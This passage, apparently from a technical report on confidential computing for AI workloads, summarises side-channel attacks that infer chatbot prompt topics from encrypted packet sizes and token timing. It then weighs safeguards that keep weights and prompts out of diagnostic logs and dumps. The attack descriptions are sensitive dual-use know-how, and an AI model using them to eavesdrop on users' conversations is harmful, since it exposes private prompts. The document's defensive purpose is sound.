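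### Prompts inferred from timing and packet sizes

Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use these sizes and timings to identify the topic of a prompt. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

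For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines missed targets and false alarms, where guessing would score about 50%. Packet sizes were usually more informative than timing. For GPT-4o mini, classifiers scored up to 98.6% using sizes alone and up to 76.7% using times alone.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find some of the target conversations without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. Their 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to establish this, because they can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that caught a fifth of the target conversations would raise five false alarms for every correct one.

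Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one topic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that the timing of encrypted answers varies with the category of the prompt and with the model. *NetEcho* (2025) describes an attempt to reconstruct conversations by using packet sizes to estimate the length of the words inside.

Timing on the GPU can also reveal the length of a text. In *PAGE404* (2026), a spy program on one partition of a shared GPU estimated how many tokens a model on another partition had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Giving the whole GPU to one VM prevents this attack, but a log with precise times could reveal similar information.

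A log that records when the model produced each token contains the same timing data that McDonald and Bar Or used. If it also records the length of each piece of text, it contains the other, more informative half of their data. Removing these fields helps little if the VM also streams its answers over the network, because the host operator can watch the packets. For an evaluation that nobody needs to follow live, it is safer to return all the answers at the end in one encrypted file, padded to a fixed size. The researcher then can't tell a slow job from a stuck one, unless the program also sends a short status message at regular intervals.

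### Safeguards and their diagnostic cost

| Safeguard | What it hides | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlisted fields | Free text, including prompts in error messages | Details of faults that nobody expected |
| Dumps that omit memory | Nearly all weights and prompts | The data that the failed kernel was using |
| Coarser times | The timing of single kernels and tokens | Short delays |
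| Aggregation | The order of events and single requests | Rare slow steps |
| Encryption to the model owner | The contents, from the host operator and the researcher | The ability to investigate alone |
| Human review | Obvious secrets in short reports | Time |

*Allowlisted fields* work best for faults the parties anticipated. The cuFFT failure described earlier would probably have appeared only as "library error", and the user needed many follow-up tests to narrow it down. An allowlist should therefore include a code for "other", and the parties should agree on how to run further tests.

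*Dumps that omit memory* still show which kernel failed, how many threads it had and where it stopped. Kaichao You recommends leaving out the GPU's global, shared, local and constant memory. Constant memory normally holds the values the program passed to the kernel, so without it an engineer may not see that an array length was wrong. The dumps still include the contents of the registers, which hold the numbers each thread was working on. An H100's registers can hold about 33 MB, so even a small dump may contain fragments of weights or activations and should stay encrypted.

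If an engineer needs the memory contents, the full dump can stay on the VM's encrypted disk. An approved script can open it there with cuda-gdb and export only the answer to a specific question, such as whether an index was past the end of the array. The disk needs room for the dump, and each new question may need a new script and another review.

*Coarser times* hide the timing of individual launches but not necessarily the model's structure. If the test program's production-mode times are rounded to the nearest millisecond, each timestamp covers about 28 of its 181 launches. This hides the delay that confidential computing adds to each launch, but not the slowdown of the whole step. Anyone can still count the 36 groups if the trace lists the kernels in order.

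Recording times more coarsely is a poor way to hide what kind of job is running, because broad patterns survive a large loss of detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a classifier distinguished AI training from other work almost as well when only one in 256 measurements was kept from physical recordings of a machine.

Aggregation has to combine different kernels as well as different steps, because a count for each kernel still shows the number of layers. A safer summary gives only the share of time spent on broad categories, such as matrix multiplication, attention and copying. Averages can hide a rare slow step, but also reporting the slowest step's time, rounded to the nearest 10 milliseconds, would reveal it without disclosing much about the model.

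A team can also share synthetic data. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) proposes that data centre operators give electricity companies synthetic power traces for capacity planning and keep the detailed records of their AI servers private. Such traces are less suited to debugging, because they may not reproduce the unusual event that caused a failure.

*Encryption to the model owner* doesn't protect the researcher from the owner, so the program has to remove prompts, activations and cache entries before it encrypts the file. The researcher also has to trust the owner's diagnosis, which could be a problem if the fault would embarrass the owner. The researcher can check the diagnosis by reproducing the fault with stand-in weights.

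*Human review* is practical only for short reports. One megabyte of text is about 170,000 words, which would take around 11 hours to read. A reviewer would also probably miss a key hidden in the last digits of a list of timings. And a reviewer who works for the model owner can't check real output for leaked prompts without seeing those prompts.

Both parties can avoid this last problem by reviewing the reporting program and the output it produces in a rehearsal with stand-in weights and harmless prompts. During the real job, software can then block any output that does not match the approved format. If a report has to include something outside that format, an independent reviewer whom both sides trust can read it first. The reviewer should work inside the protected environment because they will see secrets from both sides.
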